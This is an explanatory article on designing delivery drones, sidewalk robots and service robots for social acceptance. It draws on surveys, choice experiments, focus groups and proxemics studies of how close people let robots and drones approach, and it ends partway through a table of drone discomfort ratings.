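# Social acceptability and human preferences as design constraints for autonomous robots and drones

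## What it means to design for acceptance

Delivery drones, sidewalk robots and service robots work among people who did not order them. Designing such a machine for acceptance means finding out what those people want from it (more distance, less noise, no filming, the right of way) and building those preferences into how and where it moves. This work draws on robotics, acoustics, survey research and the ethics of technology. It has become more urgent as companies move from trials to ordinary service. Amazon planned to bring drone delivery to nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon’s Texas drone deliveries face complaints over noise, privacy, and mishaps*.

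The machines differ in size and in where they operate. Khaleej Times' *Fast delivery vs peace and privacy* (2026) describes an Amazon drone that weighs 83 pounds (38 kilograms), carries up to 5 pounds and flies to addresses within 7.5 miles of its base. A sidewalk robot is a wheeled box about the size of a picnic cooler that carries meals along the pavement and navigates by cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Jacobs' *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* puts the fleet of Serve Robotics, an American operator, at roughly 2,000, up from about 100 a year before. Service robots work inside buildings and homes. Brookings' *How humans respond to robots* gives the example of a hospital robot that brings nurses fresh linen and carries clinical samples.

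Any of these machines can be safe and lawful but still unwelcome, because permits and safety tests don't measure whether the neighbours want it. In Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, Amazon had zoning approval from the city and clearance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, but residents under the drones' flight path still complained.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance is how people respond to a machine, including whether they use it, tolerate it, complain about it or oppose it. Acceptability is whether the machine's behaviour deserves acceptance, judged by criteria such as safety, fairness and consent. A survey can measure acceptance but cannot settle acceptability, because the respondents may not have known the facts, had a choice or been the right people to ask.

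The distinction follows Taebi's (2016) *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, which uses nuclear waste as its main case. Taebi counts toleration as acceptance, while other scholars require active agreement and so don't treat a lack of protest as evidence of acceptance. Taebi's broader definition is more useful for robots and drones because most of the people affected neither agree nor protest.

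People can tolerate something unfair. For *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’*, Boucher (2015) ran four focus groups on the civilian use of drones, three in Manchester and one in Milan, with about eight people in each. Participants largely agreed that drones would bring more surveillance and that this would be bad. Many in Manchester were resigned to it anyway, because they had lived with closed-circuit cameras for decades and saw no way to stop drone surveillance. Boucher calls this acquiescence. Some participants asked mainly for drones that they could neither see nor hear. A designer who aimed only for acceptance could give them a silent, inconspicuous camera drone, which would draw few complaints but allow just as much surveillance.

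People can also reject something harmless. Brookings retells a possibly apocryphal story that the first seat-belt reminders of the 1960s spoke, and that owners invited the neighbours round to hear the car talk. Once the novelty wore off, they resented taking orders from it, and manufacturers switched to a beep. In the story, drivers objected to the manner of the reminder, which was easy to change. A designer can therefore learn from a rejection even when it is mistaken about harm.

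Fear of drone cameras is harder to assess. In *Trusting the Sky!* (Wang, 2025), Swiss drone professionals said they did not share the public's fear of spying. One said this was because drones now use their cameras mostly for navigation. Whether that makes the fear groundless depends on who can see the pictures and how long the operator keeps them, and a person in a garden cannot check either.

### Why acceptance alone is a poor target

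Wang argues that developers and policymakers who put acceptance first have often looked for the rollout that would provoke the least backlash and neglected whether the technology agreed with moral principles. Objecting also takes time, money and confidence, so the rollout that provokes the least backlash may well be one that affects the people with the fewest means to object.

Taebi likewise warns that attention to acceptance alone can hide ethical problems, and several of the problems found with nuclear plants also apply to robots. People may agree to a project on the basis of poor information. In Louisiana, a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that the plant would enrich uranium. It also passed over the communities closest to the proposed sites and consulted others farther away. A citywide poll on drone delivery could similarly overlook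 the few streets where flights converge. In CBS News' *Amazon drone delivery service drawing noise complaints from Richardson residents*, one resident says that some homes get hundreds of flights a day while the neighbour across the street may see none. Compensation for a burden is often fair, but it can become a bribe when nobody has settled who decides what burden a community may reasonably accept in return.

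The opposite mistake is to leave acceptability to ethicists and engineers, which overrides the people affected. Taebi gives three reasons against this. First, anyone who bears a risk has a moral right to know about it and to have a say. Second, people in a democracy hold different values, and an analysis that ignores them in effect favours one set. Third, residents know things that outsiders do not. For example, in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, a councillor in Glendale, California, says the town's pavements are not particularly wide, which matters for a robot that has to share them.

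Affected people have a right to a say, and their wishes count as claims and as evidence, but no single wish is final. If each person had a veto, one household could close a flight route for a whole town, and modern societies could build little. Taebi takes this point from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

Taebi proposes combining the two sides through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the political philosopher John Rawls. People start with judgements about particular cases (the robot should have waited for the old man), compare them with general rules (machines give way to walkers) and broader moral theory (everyone has an equal claim to the pavement), and revise whichever fits worst until all three agree. The method forces people to state their reasons, but it does not guarantee that they will converge, and the result depends heavily on whose judgements are included at the start.

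Boucher draws the more practical conclusion that developers should make drones acceptable to citizens instead of making citizens accept drones. A European industry and policy group had proposed the reverse. It assumed that the public saw drones as killing machines, and it wanted to "give to the citizens a different vision". Boucher's participants hardly mentioned killing machines. They approved of police and rescue drones, but many thought that hobby flying and parcel delivery brought too little benefit to justify the intrusion. A publicity campaign against the killing-machine image would not have addressed that objection. However, four small groups cannot represent two countries, and the participants knew little about drones beforehand.

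### Who is affected

The work therefore begins with a list of the people a machine affects. Any group left off that list will also be left out of the surveys and the software.

Customers are the most obvious group to consider. They are also the easiest to satisfy, because they chose the service and can stop using it with little trouble. ConsumerAffairs reported that a woman near Houston was reluctant to order by drone again after her parcel landed in her swimming pool.

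Operators are the companies that run the machines and the staff who supervise them remotely. They have money at stake. Serve Robotics took in $2.7 million in 2025 and lost more than $100 million, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*, so it has strong reasons to want more trips from each robot. The public also judges operators. Scheer and Sonnberger argue that when people accept or refuse a technology, they are fundamentally responding to the actors responsible for it. The focus groups in Manchester and Milan fit that view, since participants trusted the police with a drone and distrusted a hobbyist. Designing a machine to behave more considerately may therefore do little to increase acceptance if people distrust its operator.

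Delivery robots also change workers' jobs. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, which has delivery drivers among its members, told MyJoyOnline that a permanent, countrywide rollout would have a "massive" human impact. Coco Robotics, another sidewalk-robot company, replies that every ten robots create one engineering job. Even if the figure is right, a courier who loses work is unlikely to get one of those jobs. Designers can't address this complaint by changing a robot's passing distance or speed limit, and they should record it as one for employers and governments to answer.

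Pavement robots affect people with disabilities, old people and small children differently from fit adults. A wheelchair user often cannot leave the kerb to get around a stalled robot, as a fit adult can. The Glendale councillor had seen a "stand-off" between a delivery robot and an elderly person. Robots can also help. Coco says its robots scan pavements and share the data with an app that helps visually impaired people avoid obstacles. Averages easily hide this group, because a behaviour that suits 95 walkers in 100 can still shut out the other five. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study with people who have mobility disabilities, notes that robots change the behaviour even of people who never use them, and that development teams need to understand this in advance.

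### Bystanders

The largest group on the list is usually the bystanders, people affected by a machine they neither ordered nor operate. Robotics researchers also call them "incidentally copresent persons", and Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) separate them from primary users, who are often customers.

Bystanders get no service in exchange for the noise or the detour, and nobody asked for their consent. HPPR's *Amazon drone delivery could soon come to more Texans* (2026) reports that many residents of Richardson learned of the drone flights only when an aircraft passed over the garden. Bystanders also can't easily avoid the disturbance without moving house or walking another way. Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* quotes a Serve Robotics official defending the company's robots in Chicago as "an option for the consumer". That is accurate for the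 person ordering lunch, but not for pedestrians, who were never offered the option.

*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, points to a recurring finding that bystanders clear the way for robots and adapt to their movement. Operators do not account for this "accommodation work", as the study terms it, and companies present the robots as needing no such help.

Bystanders also show up poorly in customer data. Amazon told CBS News that fewer than 1% of customer service inquiries about its drone programme concern noise. But people who have never ordered from the service may not think to call customer service, or may complain to the city instead, so the figure is weak evidence about the people under the route.

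The standard academic tools have a similar gap. The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, holds that people who find a system useful and easy to use form an intention to use it, and that this intention predicts actual use. The model works tolerably well for office software, but it doesn't fit a man walking his dog past a delivery robot. The robot is not his to use, so its ease of use is irrelevant to him, and his lack of intention to use it doesn't help predict whether he will step aside, write to the council or tip the robot over. Later versions added factors such as social influence, perceived safety and anxiety about robots, but they too mostly assume that the person intends to use the machine.

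Abrams and colleagues made this objection in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models* (2021) and proposed "existence acceptance" instead, meaning a person's passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) measured it in 176 Germans and 169 Japanese in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* Respondents saw one picture of a street-cleaning robot about a metre long, read a description of meeting it, and rated on a seven-point scale whether they would accept such robots in their city. Average acceptance was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. Trust and social norms had the largest positive effects in both countries. Perceived usefulness directly affected acceptance only among the Germans. Among the Japanese, trust raised acceptance directly and fear lowered it.

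So usefulness keeps some of the role older models gave it, at least in Germany. The causal claims need caution, because an algorithm inferred them from answers people gave in one sitting, and nobody in the study met a robot. People who rate a picture of a robot favourably may feel differently after meeting one dozens of times on a narrow pavement. Someone who is resigned to robots can also score high on existence acceptance.

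### The forms a wish can take

A designer who knows that people want a robot to keep its distance can treat that preference as a hard constraint, a penalty to weigh against other goals, or a right that belongs to a person.

A hard constraint is a limit the machine may not cross, whatever it would gain. The planning software rejects every route that breaks the limit, then compares the rest. Minimum passing distances, operating hours (Richardson allows drone deliveries from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m.) and prohibited areas (Toronto has kept robots off its sidewalks since 2021) can all work this way. The main advantage is that outsiders can check compliance, as a neighbour with a watch can tell whether a drone flew at 9 p.m. A constraint also protects a small group as firmly as a large one, because it applies however many customers are waiting. However, a one-metre rule treats 99 centimetres as a violation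 and 101 as acceptable, and in a dense crowd it may leave the robot no permitted move.

A cost, or soft constraint, is a penalty that the software weighs against time, energy and other aims. If each second of delay adds one penalty point and brushing close past a pedestrian adds ten, the robot will take an eight-second detour to avoid the pedestrian but not a twelve-second one. A reward function combines these points into a score that the machine tries to maximise, with costs counted as negative rewards. Costs suit wishes that come in degrees or conflict with each other, as most do. Human managers make similar trade-offs. After complaints in Richardson, Amazon kept flying but sent some outbound flights over a commercial area and raised their average altitude to 225 feet. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the weights, and the pedestrian never sees them. If the operator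 sets the penalty for delay high enough, the robot will brush past pedestrians to avoid even a short detour.

A right gives the person affected part of the decision by letting them refuse the machine, stop it, or complain and expect an answer. This helps where people differ too much for any single setting to suit them, and where the designer has failed to foresee something. It also gives a little say to bystanders, who never had a chance to consent. The evidence that people value such control is suggestive but thin. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study in which passers-by could step in when a robot's software was uncertain, two interviewees preferred this to full autonomy, and said they liked having control and felt safer for it. But exercising a right takes effort from people who did not ask for the machine, and rights favour those who know where to complain. They can also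 be abused. The Business Times describes men who toppled a delivery robot and filmed it for an online audience, and a stop button open to every passer-by would give such people another way to interfere.

The choice among these forms should depend more on why people want something than on how many ask for it. There is a good case for making a wheelchair user's need for a clear path a hard constraint even if hardly anyone mentions it, while a general preference for a little more room can usually be a cost. The forms also depend on each other. A resident's right to refuse overflights has no effect until an engineer marks that airspace as closed on the drone's map.

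## Asking people: surveys, choice experiments and group deliberation

Before designers can turn people's wishes into limits, penalties or rights, somebody has to find out what those wishes are, and the obvious way is to ask. Attitude surveys take the least effort to answer, since respondents only tick boxes. In choice experiments, people give up one thing for another. In focus groups and design exercises, they take in information, weigh it up and explain themselves. All of these methods collect stated preferences, which are what people say they want, rather than preferences that researchers infer from behaviour.

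### Attitude surveys

Researchers who study drones have relied mostly on attitude surveys. Wang, Mutzner and Blanchet (2023), in *Societal acceptance of urban drones*, reviewed 96 publications and found that 51 were surveys. They acknowledged that surveys are appealing because they produce numbers, but warned that the field may rely too heavily on one method and miss detail that interviews and focus groups pick up. Coverage is also geographically uneven, as 34 of the 82 publications about an identifiable place concerned the United States.

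The baseline for Europe is *Study on the societal acceptance of Urban Air Mobility in Europe* (2021), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out with the consulting firm McKinsey between November 2020 and April 2021. Urban air mobility means carrying passengers and goods over cities, including by air taxi and delivery drone. According to Future Transport-News' *EASA Publishes Results of First EU Study on Citizens’ Acceptance*, the agency polled 4,000 people online in six urban areas, including Barcelona, Budapest, Hamburg and Milan, and added more than 40 interviews and a noise simulation test. International Airport Review reported that 83% of respondents had a positive initial attitude and 71% were ready to try such a service. Answers were similar across cities, and emergency and medical flights had strong support.

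The two headline figures support only limited conclusions. The 71% were answering as possible customers, and someone willing to try an air taxi may still object to a route over their bedroom. The 83% were judging a whole industry that EASA expected to arrive in three to five years, so few of them can have experienced it. Neither figure measures how many flights people would tolerate, at what height or at what hour.

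EASA's questions about worries are a little more useful. In *Urban Air Mobility 10 Key Survey Results*, 37% to 44% of respondents picked safety and 28% to 38% picked noise, depending on whether the question was about drones or air taxis. These results give designers reason to work on both, but don't show how much noise people would accept for a given gain in safety. Half the respondents also said they would trust the technology more if European authorities at all levels worked together on security rules, but manufacturers can't achieve that through aircraft design.

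The next large European survey, reported in AiRMOUR's *Public and stakeholder acceptance* (2022), built on EASA's work but focused on emergency medical services. It covered Norway, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Germany. More than 1,100 people took part, according to UAS Vision's *EU-Funded Project Surveys 1,000 citizens on Drones and Urban Air Mobility*. Support for drones that carry blood to hospitals is poor evidence of support for drones that carry takeaways, so such a survey would do little to support a permit application for food delivery.

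More recent surveys have asked about robots in particular situations. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026 about chatbots and robots that read people's moods and intentions and respond to them. Each person rated 12 scenarios, which combined four situations (a suggestion to take a work break, an alert that an elderly parent has fallen, directions in a hospital, and an alert to a care team that a patient is distressed) with three kinds of agent (a chatbot, an autonomous robot, and a remotely operated robot). For each scenario, respondents rated on a five-point scale whether they would seek out the service, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it.

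People supported having these services available to others more than they were willing to use them themselves. The gap averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four-fifths of one step on the five-point scale, and it appeared in all 12 scenarios. Willingness to use the service was highest for the chatbot that reports a fall (0.71) and lowest for the remotely operated robot that suggests a break (0.43). Mathur and colleagues conclude that pollsters should ask about support and willingness to use separately, because general support overstates how many people would use the service themselves.

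Neither question quite measures a bystander's acceptance, though, because respondents can be glad that a robot exists for others without having to put up with it themselves. A survey for sidewalk robots would need a further question, such as "Would you accept your neighbours' deliveries passing you here ten times a day?"

Survey results also depend on who is sampled. Mathur and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and half of their respondents used a chatbot every day. Average willingness to use the services was 0.45 among the quarter who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest and 0.72 among the quarter who rated it highest. A panel that attracts people who are comfortable with technology will therefore tend to show more willingness than the general public. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human. This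 kept doubts about competence out of the ratings, but real machines are not guaranteed to perform that well.

Surveys help engineers more when the questions are about a particular manoeuvre. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) sketched nine encounters with a self-driving golf cart, with a top speed of 9.5 mph (15 km/h), in a shopping mall or airport terminal. They recruited 131 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 116 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned 57 to the role of pedestrian and 59 to the role of passenger.

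The two groups disagreed about what should happen when a cart is stuck behind a walker with no room to overtake. Most passengers wanted the cart to stay behind until the way was clear, while most pedestrians said they would move to the right and let it pass. Some pedestrians wanted to let a faster vehicle through, but several wrote that they felt anxious with a cart behind them or feared that it would hit them. An engineer who saw only their votes could therefore wrongly design the cart to rely on people moving aside. When people would move out of fear, the considerate response is for the cart to hang back.

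Other answers translate more directly into rules. When a cart and a pedestrian were about to cross paths at right angles, respondents rated stopping or slowing down as safer than swerving without slowing. They also thought a cart should stop for a running child rather than steer around the child. In a corridor where everyone walked the same way, pedestrians preferred the cart on the left, usually because faster traffic keeps left on North American roads. The preference would presumably reverse in Britain. When a cart met a lone pedestrian, pedestrians had no clear preference about which side it passed on.

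Golchoubian and colleagues call these norms tentative. A sketch seen from above doesn't convey the cart's sound, real size or motion. Respondents may also have relied on the rules of the road because they had no experience of sharing a mall with such a vehicle. The survey can therefore suggest that a cart should brake for a crossing pedestrian, but not how far away it should start braking.

### Choice experiments

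A choice experiment makes people trade one feature against another, whereas a rating scale lets them ask for fast delivery, low prices, silent drones and no flights overhead all at once. Respondents see two or more options described by the same features at different levels and pick one, usually several times. The researcher has to vary the features independently, because if every quiet option were also expensive, the effect of noise on people's choices couldn't be separated from the effect of price.

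The standard way to analyse the choices is the logit model. It assumes that each option gives a person some utility, a number for how much they value it. One part of the utility, written *V*, depends on the features that the researcher listed. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the amount of each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The other part is random and stands for everything the researcher did not record, such as a baby who sleeps in the afternoon. With two options, A and B, the probability that a person picks A is

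P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

where *e* is about 2.718. If the two options have equal values of *V*, the probability is 50%, and it climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. The researcher does not know the weights beforehand. A computer searches for the set of weights under which the choices that people really made would have been most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that this search gives a weight of −0.04 for each daily overflight and +0.02 for each dollar a month in compensation. Plan A brings ten overflights a day and pays residents $15 a month. Plan B brings five and pays nothing. Then

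V_A = 10 × (−0.04) + 15 × 0.02 = −0.10

V_B = 5 × (−0.04) = −0.20

Plan A's utility is 0.10 higher, so the formula gives it a 52.5% chance of being picked. If the payment falls to $10, both plans have a utility of −0.20 and the chance is even. A payment of $10 a month therefore offsets five more overflights a day, or $2 for each one. Dividing the overflight weight by the payment weight gives the same figure (0.04 / 0.02 = 2). Utility has no natural unit, so a single weight means little, but the ratio is in dollars.

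An engineer can use that ratio as a cost in route planning. One daily flight over 100 homes would carry a penalty of $200 a month, so a detour over empty land that cost the operator $150 would be worth taking.

The data may not support a price of $100 a month for 50 overflights. Suppose the survey only offered plans with up to ten flights. Within that range, a straight line in which each flight lowers utility by 0.04 is almost impossible to tell from a gentle curve in which *n* flights lower it by 0.035*n* + 0.0005*n*². The two agree exactly at ten flights and differ by at most about 63 cents a month below that. At 50 flights the line implies $100 and the curve $150, and the survey responses can't show which is right because nobody chose between plans with that many flights.

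There are also reasons to expect a nonlinear relationship. Richardson allows deliveries for 13 hours a day, so five flights a day would come about every two and a half hours, and 50 about every 16 minutes. At the higher rate, the noise becomes part of the day rather than an occasional interruption. A household may also value its hundredth dollar less than its first.

An average price also obscures differences between residents. Some may barely notice a drone and others may refuse it at any price, so a payment of $2 would be more than the first group needs and would not persuade the second. Researchers can estimate separate weights for different groups if they have surveyed enough people in each. Even then, the price only describes a trade that people would make, and it doesn't settle Taebi's worry that compensation can become a bribe. The price also depends on the direction of payment, because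 people usually ask for more to put up with a nuisance than they would pay to be rid of it. Asking residents what they would pay for quiet assumes that the quiet isn't already theirs.

The simple logit model can also mislead a council when some options are nearly identical. Suppose residents split evenly between delivery by van and by drone, and the survey then adds a second drone company with the same noise and price. The van would probably keep half the votes and the two drone companies would share the rest, but the model predicts a third for each, giving drones two-thirds. More elaborate models account for similar options, so a council should ask which kind the consultants used.

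The results of a choice experiment also depend on who takes part. Customers can weigh a delivery fee against a shorter wait, and their choices help an operator set prices. Wang and colleagues found that discussion of delivery drones has focused on economic questions such as willingness to adopt the service, which leaves out the people the drones fly over.

### Focus groups and value-sensitive design

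A choice experiment can only test the features its designers thought to include. Focus groups can reveal features they missed. Boucher held focus groups on drones in Manchester and Milan, and kept the subject secret until each session had started, to avoid attracting people with strong views and to stop participants from reading up beforehand. The facilitator asked open questions, mostly about what came to mind, and showed short texts and videos that described drones without arguing for or against them. In the first round, participants raised privacy without being prompted, along with an incident in which a drone flew a political flag over a football match and set off a fight.

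Over the two hours, participants kept returning to the image of a sky full of drones. They also feared what Boucher calls function creep, in which the authorities allow drones for rescue work and then let them spread to trivial errands. They were judging the first drone as the start of a great many. A survey about a single overflight would miss this objection, and quieter rotors would not address it, though a cap on the total number of flights might. Some participants also wanted permits tied to particular purposes, and the same requirements for drone operators as for drivers, including licences, registration and compulsory insurance.

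The material a facilitator shows can influence a group even when it looks neutral. The strength of support for military drones surprised the facilitator, and Boucher suspected that the clips were partly responsible because they left out the controversies about combat use. One fluent speaker can also sway a small group. Nor can the group show how many people in the city share an objection.

The objections then have to reach the engineers in a form they can use. One way to do this is value-sensitive design, a method developed by Batya Friedman and her colleagues. A value here is anything that a person or group considers important in life. The designers identify whom the machine affects and which values are at stake, ask those people about the values, and examine which technical features support or damage each one. They go back and forth between these tasks as the design changes.

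For a sidewalk robot, one such value might be free movement. The team turns it into a norm, such as that nobody should have to leave the sidewalk because of a robot, and then into a requirement, such as that the robot may wait only where a wheelchair can still get past. This translation can easily go wrong. Another team might start from the same value and fit the robot with a loud beep that makes pedestrians move out of its way. Both teams could claim to have designed for free movement, so it helps to check the finished requirement with the people who raised the concern.

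### Participatory value evaluation

Participatory value evaluation lets many more people do some of this reflection. Participants take the role of the decision-maker and read about the possible measures and the effects of each. They then choose among the measures within a fixed budget and write down their reasons. Economists devised the method to assess public policy, and the Dutch government has used it for COVID-19 measures, transport and flood protection.

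A city could apply this method to delivery drones. Each resident might get 100 points to spend on quieter rotors (50 points), routes along main roads (40), a register of homes to avoid (35) or a ban on evening flights (30). The survey would show how each measure changes noise, delivery times and prices. All four measures together would take 155 points, so residents would have to choose the ones that mattered most to them.

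A military example shows how far the results of design tasks can differ from answers to a direct question. In the spring of 2023, researchers asked 1,980 Australians from an online panel whether they supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets; 54% did and 33% did not. The participants then completed two design tasks, one for an autonomous submarine that clears mines and one for an autonomous drone that drops bombs. The budget covered at most about a quarter of the available options.

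The opponents chose many different combinations of features instead of spending everything on human control, and their choices gave people widely varying degrees of control over the machines. Among all participants, 31% left the submarine fully autonomous, 61% wanted it to ask permission only when it was less than 99% certain that it had found a mine, and 7% wanted tighter control. For the drone, 28% paid for human help with decisions, fewer than paid for video recordings of the bombings (40%) or an emergency communication system (39%).

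Participants' written reasons help explain the pattern. Many thought a mistake deep under water would hurt few people, while a mistake with bombs could kill bystanders. Of those who had left the submarine without human control, 23% added it to the drone. A yes-or-no question about "autonomous systems" had not distinguished between the two machines.

The tasks took both machines as given, so the results don't show that opponents had come to accept them. Someone who wanted neither machine could leave the designs unchanged but could not vote against building them. A city that ran the exercise on delivery drones would need to offer "no flights here" as a full option, with its consequences described like those of the other options. Prices also affect the outcome, since doubling the cost of human control would presumably have made it less popular. The percentages for the two machines are not strictly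 comparable, because participants set the submarine's features on sliders but could only accept or reject the drone's.

Participants' explanations also showed that many wanted the video recordings for purposes other than accountability, the value the researchers had included them to represent. These purposes included settling disputes about what the drone had hit and improving the machine. If the researchers had only counted choices, they would have mistaken these participants' choices for support for accountability. This kind of mismatch between a value and the feature meant to represent it can undermine value-sensitive design.

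### Answers about machines people have not met

People often answer differently when nothing depends on their answer, an error called hypothetical bias. Attitude surveys are very prone to it because respondents can rate privacy, safety and human control all extremely important without giving anything up. Choice experiments and fixed budgets make people choose between things they value, but the sacrifice is still hypothetical. A resident who accepts $2 a month for imagined overflights may want far more after a week of real ones. Residents who suspect that the company will really pay also have a reason to ask for more from the start.

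Researchers can reduce the bias but not remove it. They can tell respondents truthfully that the results will influence a decision, or ask how sure they are of each answer and treat the doubtful ones with caution. The best check is to make the choice real for some respondents. For example, an operator could offer a few dozen households real payments for flights during a trial and see whether they accept the price estimated from the survey. Focus groups can show the same bias, since participants can approve of rescue drones in a meeting without facing any consequences.

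Lack of experience is a separate problem, because people can answer sincerely and still be guessing. In the 2026 American survey, 72.5% of respondents had never used a robot. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that first encounters don't reliably predict later ones either. It draws on interviews with ten people in Dubai whose organisations had deployed service robots. One organisation had run the same delivery robot at the Expo 2020 world fair and in a residential district. At the fair, visitors constantly stood in its way, touched its screen and tried to give it orders. If it tried to go round them, they kept playing, so the best tactic was to stop until they got bored. In the residential district, where it worked for a year and a half, people mostly understood that it was making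 deliveries and played with it less.

A questionnaire would have recorded reactions to a novelty at the fair and to a familiar machine in the district. However, the account comes from the people who ran the robot, and the neighbours might describe that year and a half differently. Getting used to a robot can also turn into the kind of resignation that Boucher heard when people talked about security cameras. It makes sense to ask the same people the same questions before a service starts, after a month and after a year, including whether they have grown to like the machine or have just given up objecting.

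Self-selection distorts the results when the people who choose to answer differ from those who don't. Hiding the topic, as Boucher did, works for a paid focus group but hardly for a council consultation. The researchers in Australia weighted their results to match the population by age, gender and education, but weighting can't add the views of people who never took part. The team acknowledged that the format may not have suited blind people, and it tried and failed to discuss the design with neurodiverse and Indigenous groups. Leaving out these groups would be a serious flaw in a study of sidewalk robots.

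Even a random sample can include too few of the people most affected by drones for their views to show in the overall result. In a city of 50,000 households where 500 live under a drone route, a random sample of 1,000 households will include about ten of those 500. If all ten disapprove, they lower the city's approval rating by at most one percentage point. Surveyors can address this by drawing a second sample from the addresses under the route, visiting households that don't reply, and reporting the two results side by side.

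## Measuring reactions to distance, movement and sound

Sketches like those of Golchoubian and colleagues can't show how far from a pedestrian a cart should start braking. To find such quantities, researchers put people near a machine, or play them a recording of it, and note how they react.

An experiment on reactions to a robot's distance, movement or sound needs a stimulus, such as a robot approaching at a set speed, as well as participants, a measure of their reaction, and controls that keep everything else the same. To learn whether speed matters, a researcher should use the same robot for the slow and fast approaches, in the same room and from the same starting point. Each participant usually goes through every condition, because people differ so much that comparing separate groups would require far more participants. The order of conditions then has to vary from person to person, because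 otherwise an apparent effect of speed could be an effect of having already encountered the robot several times.

### Personal space and the stop-distance test

The American anthropologist Edward Hall introduced the term proxemics in the 1960s for the study of how people use the space between them. He divided that space into an intimate zone (up to about 0.45 metres), a personal zone (to 1.2 metres), a social zone (to about 3.6 metres) and a public zone beyond. Robotics researchers adopted the zones, and many still use them to choose test distances, although Hall was describing how people behave with each other.

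The distances people keep from robots fit Hall's zones only loosely. *Come Closer* (2023) studied a stationary robot receptionist in a natural setting. People who spoke to the robot stood 0.41 to 1.47 metres away, while those who communicated with it without speaking stood 0.23 to 2.08 metres away, a range that runs from Hall's intimate zone into his social zone. These visitors walked up to the robot and chose where to stand, which people cannot do when a robot approaches them.

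A stop-distance experiment lets the participant halt the robot. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, tested 41 people aged 18 to 44 with a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall. Each participant sat while the robot walked straight towards them from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second, and clicked a mouse when it came as close as they found comfortable. After a practice run, they did this eight times in random order, with the robot's arms in four positions, in both a narrow room and one twice as wide.

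The robot stopped an average of 62 centimetres away in the narrow room and 66 in the wide one when its arms were down, and 98 centimetres away in both rooms when its arms were stretched 45 centimetres forward. These distances run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so the gaps between bodies were smaller. Participants added only 31 to 36 centimetres for the 45-centimetre reach, so they let the hands come closer than they had let the torso come when the arms were down. The design can't show whether they were judging the hands, the torso or the whole posture.

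An average distance makes a poor limit, because a robot that stops there has already come too close for many people. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated the distance that would satisfy 80% of participants, which was 0.88 metres with the robot's arms down and 1.47 metres with them stretched out. They estimated that at 1.10 metres about 8% of people would already have stopped a robot with its arms down, and 36% one with its arms stretched out. A robot that keeps to the 80% distance still comes too close for one person in five. That is a serious defect if those people are mostly old or unsteady on their feet, but Gao and colleagues couldn't check this because their participants came from a university community and none was over 44.

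Stopping distance also misses some discomfort. Room width made no detectable difference to where people stopped the robot, but 36 of the 41 said they felt more constrained by it in the narrow room. Comfort ratings were also slightly lower there, and pupils were wider, which can be a sign of arousal or mental effort. Asking people for their reasons is also imperfect. Thirty-five of the 41 said approach speed had influenced their decisions, although the robot walked at the same speed every time. A faster robot may well have bothered them, but this experiment couldn't test that.

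Researchers who vary the robot's speed have to account for how far it travels before it stops. If it stops half a second after a person decides to halt it, a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in that time, and one moving at 1 metre per second covers 50. Researchers who record only the final position can therefore overestimate how close people were willing to let the faster robot come. Participants in these tests may also tolerate a closer approach than pedestrians would, because they control when the robot stops.

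Researchers can instead fix the distance and ask people how they feel. In *SensHRPS* (2025), seated participants chatted with a robot for three minutes at each of four distances, starting at 2 metres and moving in to 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres, and filled in a questionnaire after each conversation. This method measures reactions to a sustained encounter rather than a split-second decision, so it suits studies of receptionist or care robots. However, the closest conversation always came last, after nine minutes of talking to the robot, so participants probably felt less discomfort at half a metre than they would have at the start.

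### Distance from drones

*Do I run away?* (Bretin, Khamis and Cross, 2023) used both kinds of measurement to compare a real drone with a virtual copy. Each of the 42 participants saw only one version. The real drone was a consumer model less than 10 centimetres across, and the virtual group saw its copy through a headset in a replica of the same room. The drone took off 4.5 metres away, hovered for a minute, flew towards the seated participant at eye level and stopped 40 centimetres from them. Participants didn't know where it would stop, and the researchers had warned them that it might malfunction. Each person went through this once at 0.25 metres per second and once at 1 metre per second.

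People found the real drone most stressful as it approached, perhaps because they couldn't tell where it would stop. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical stress rating was 1.9 while the drone hovered far away, 4.4 as it approached and 3.4 once it was hovering 40 centimetres away. The faster approach produced slightly higher ratings than the slower one, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

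The researchers then moved the drone back in steps and asked for a discomfort rating from 0 to 100 at each one. Bretin (2025), in *Beyond boundaries*, gives these typical ratings:

| Distance | Real drone | Virtual drone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| 83 cm | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| 120 cm | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 240 cm | 9.8 | 20.9 |
| 360 cm | 8.5 | 19.0 |
| 450 cm | 6.9 | 14.0 |

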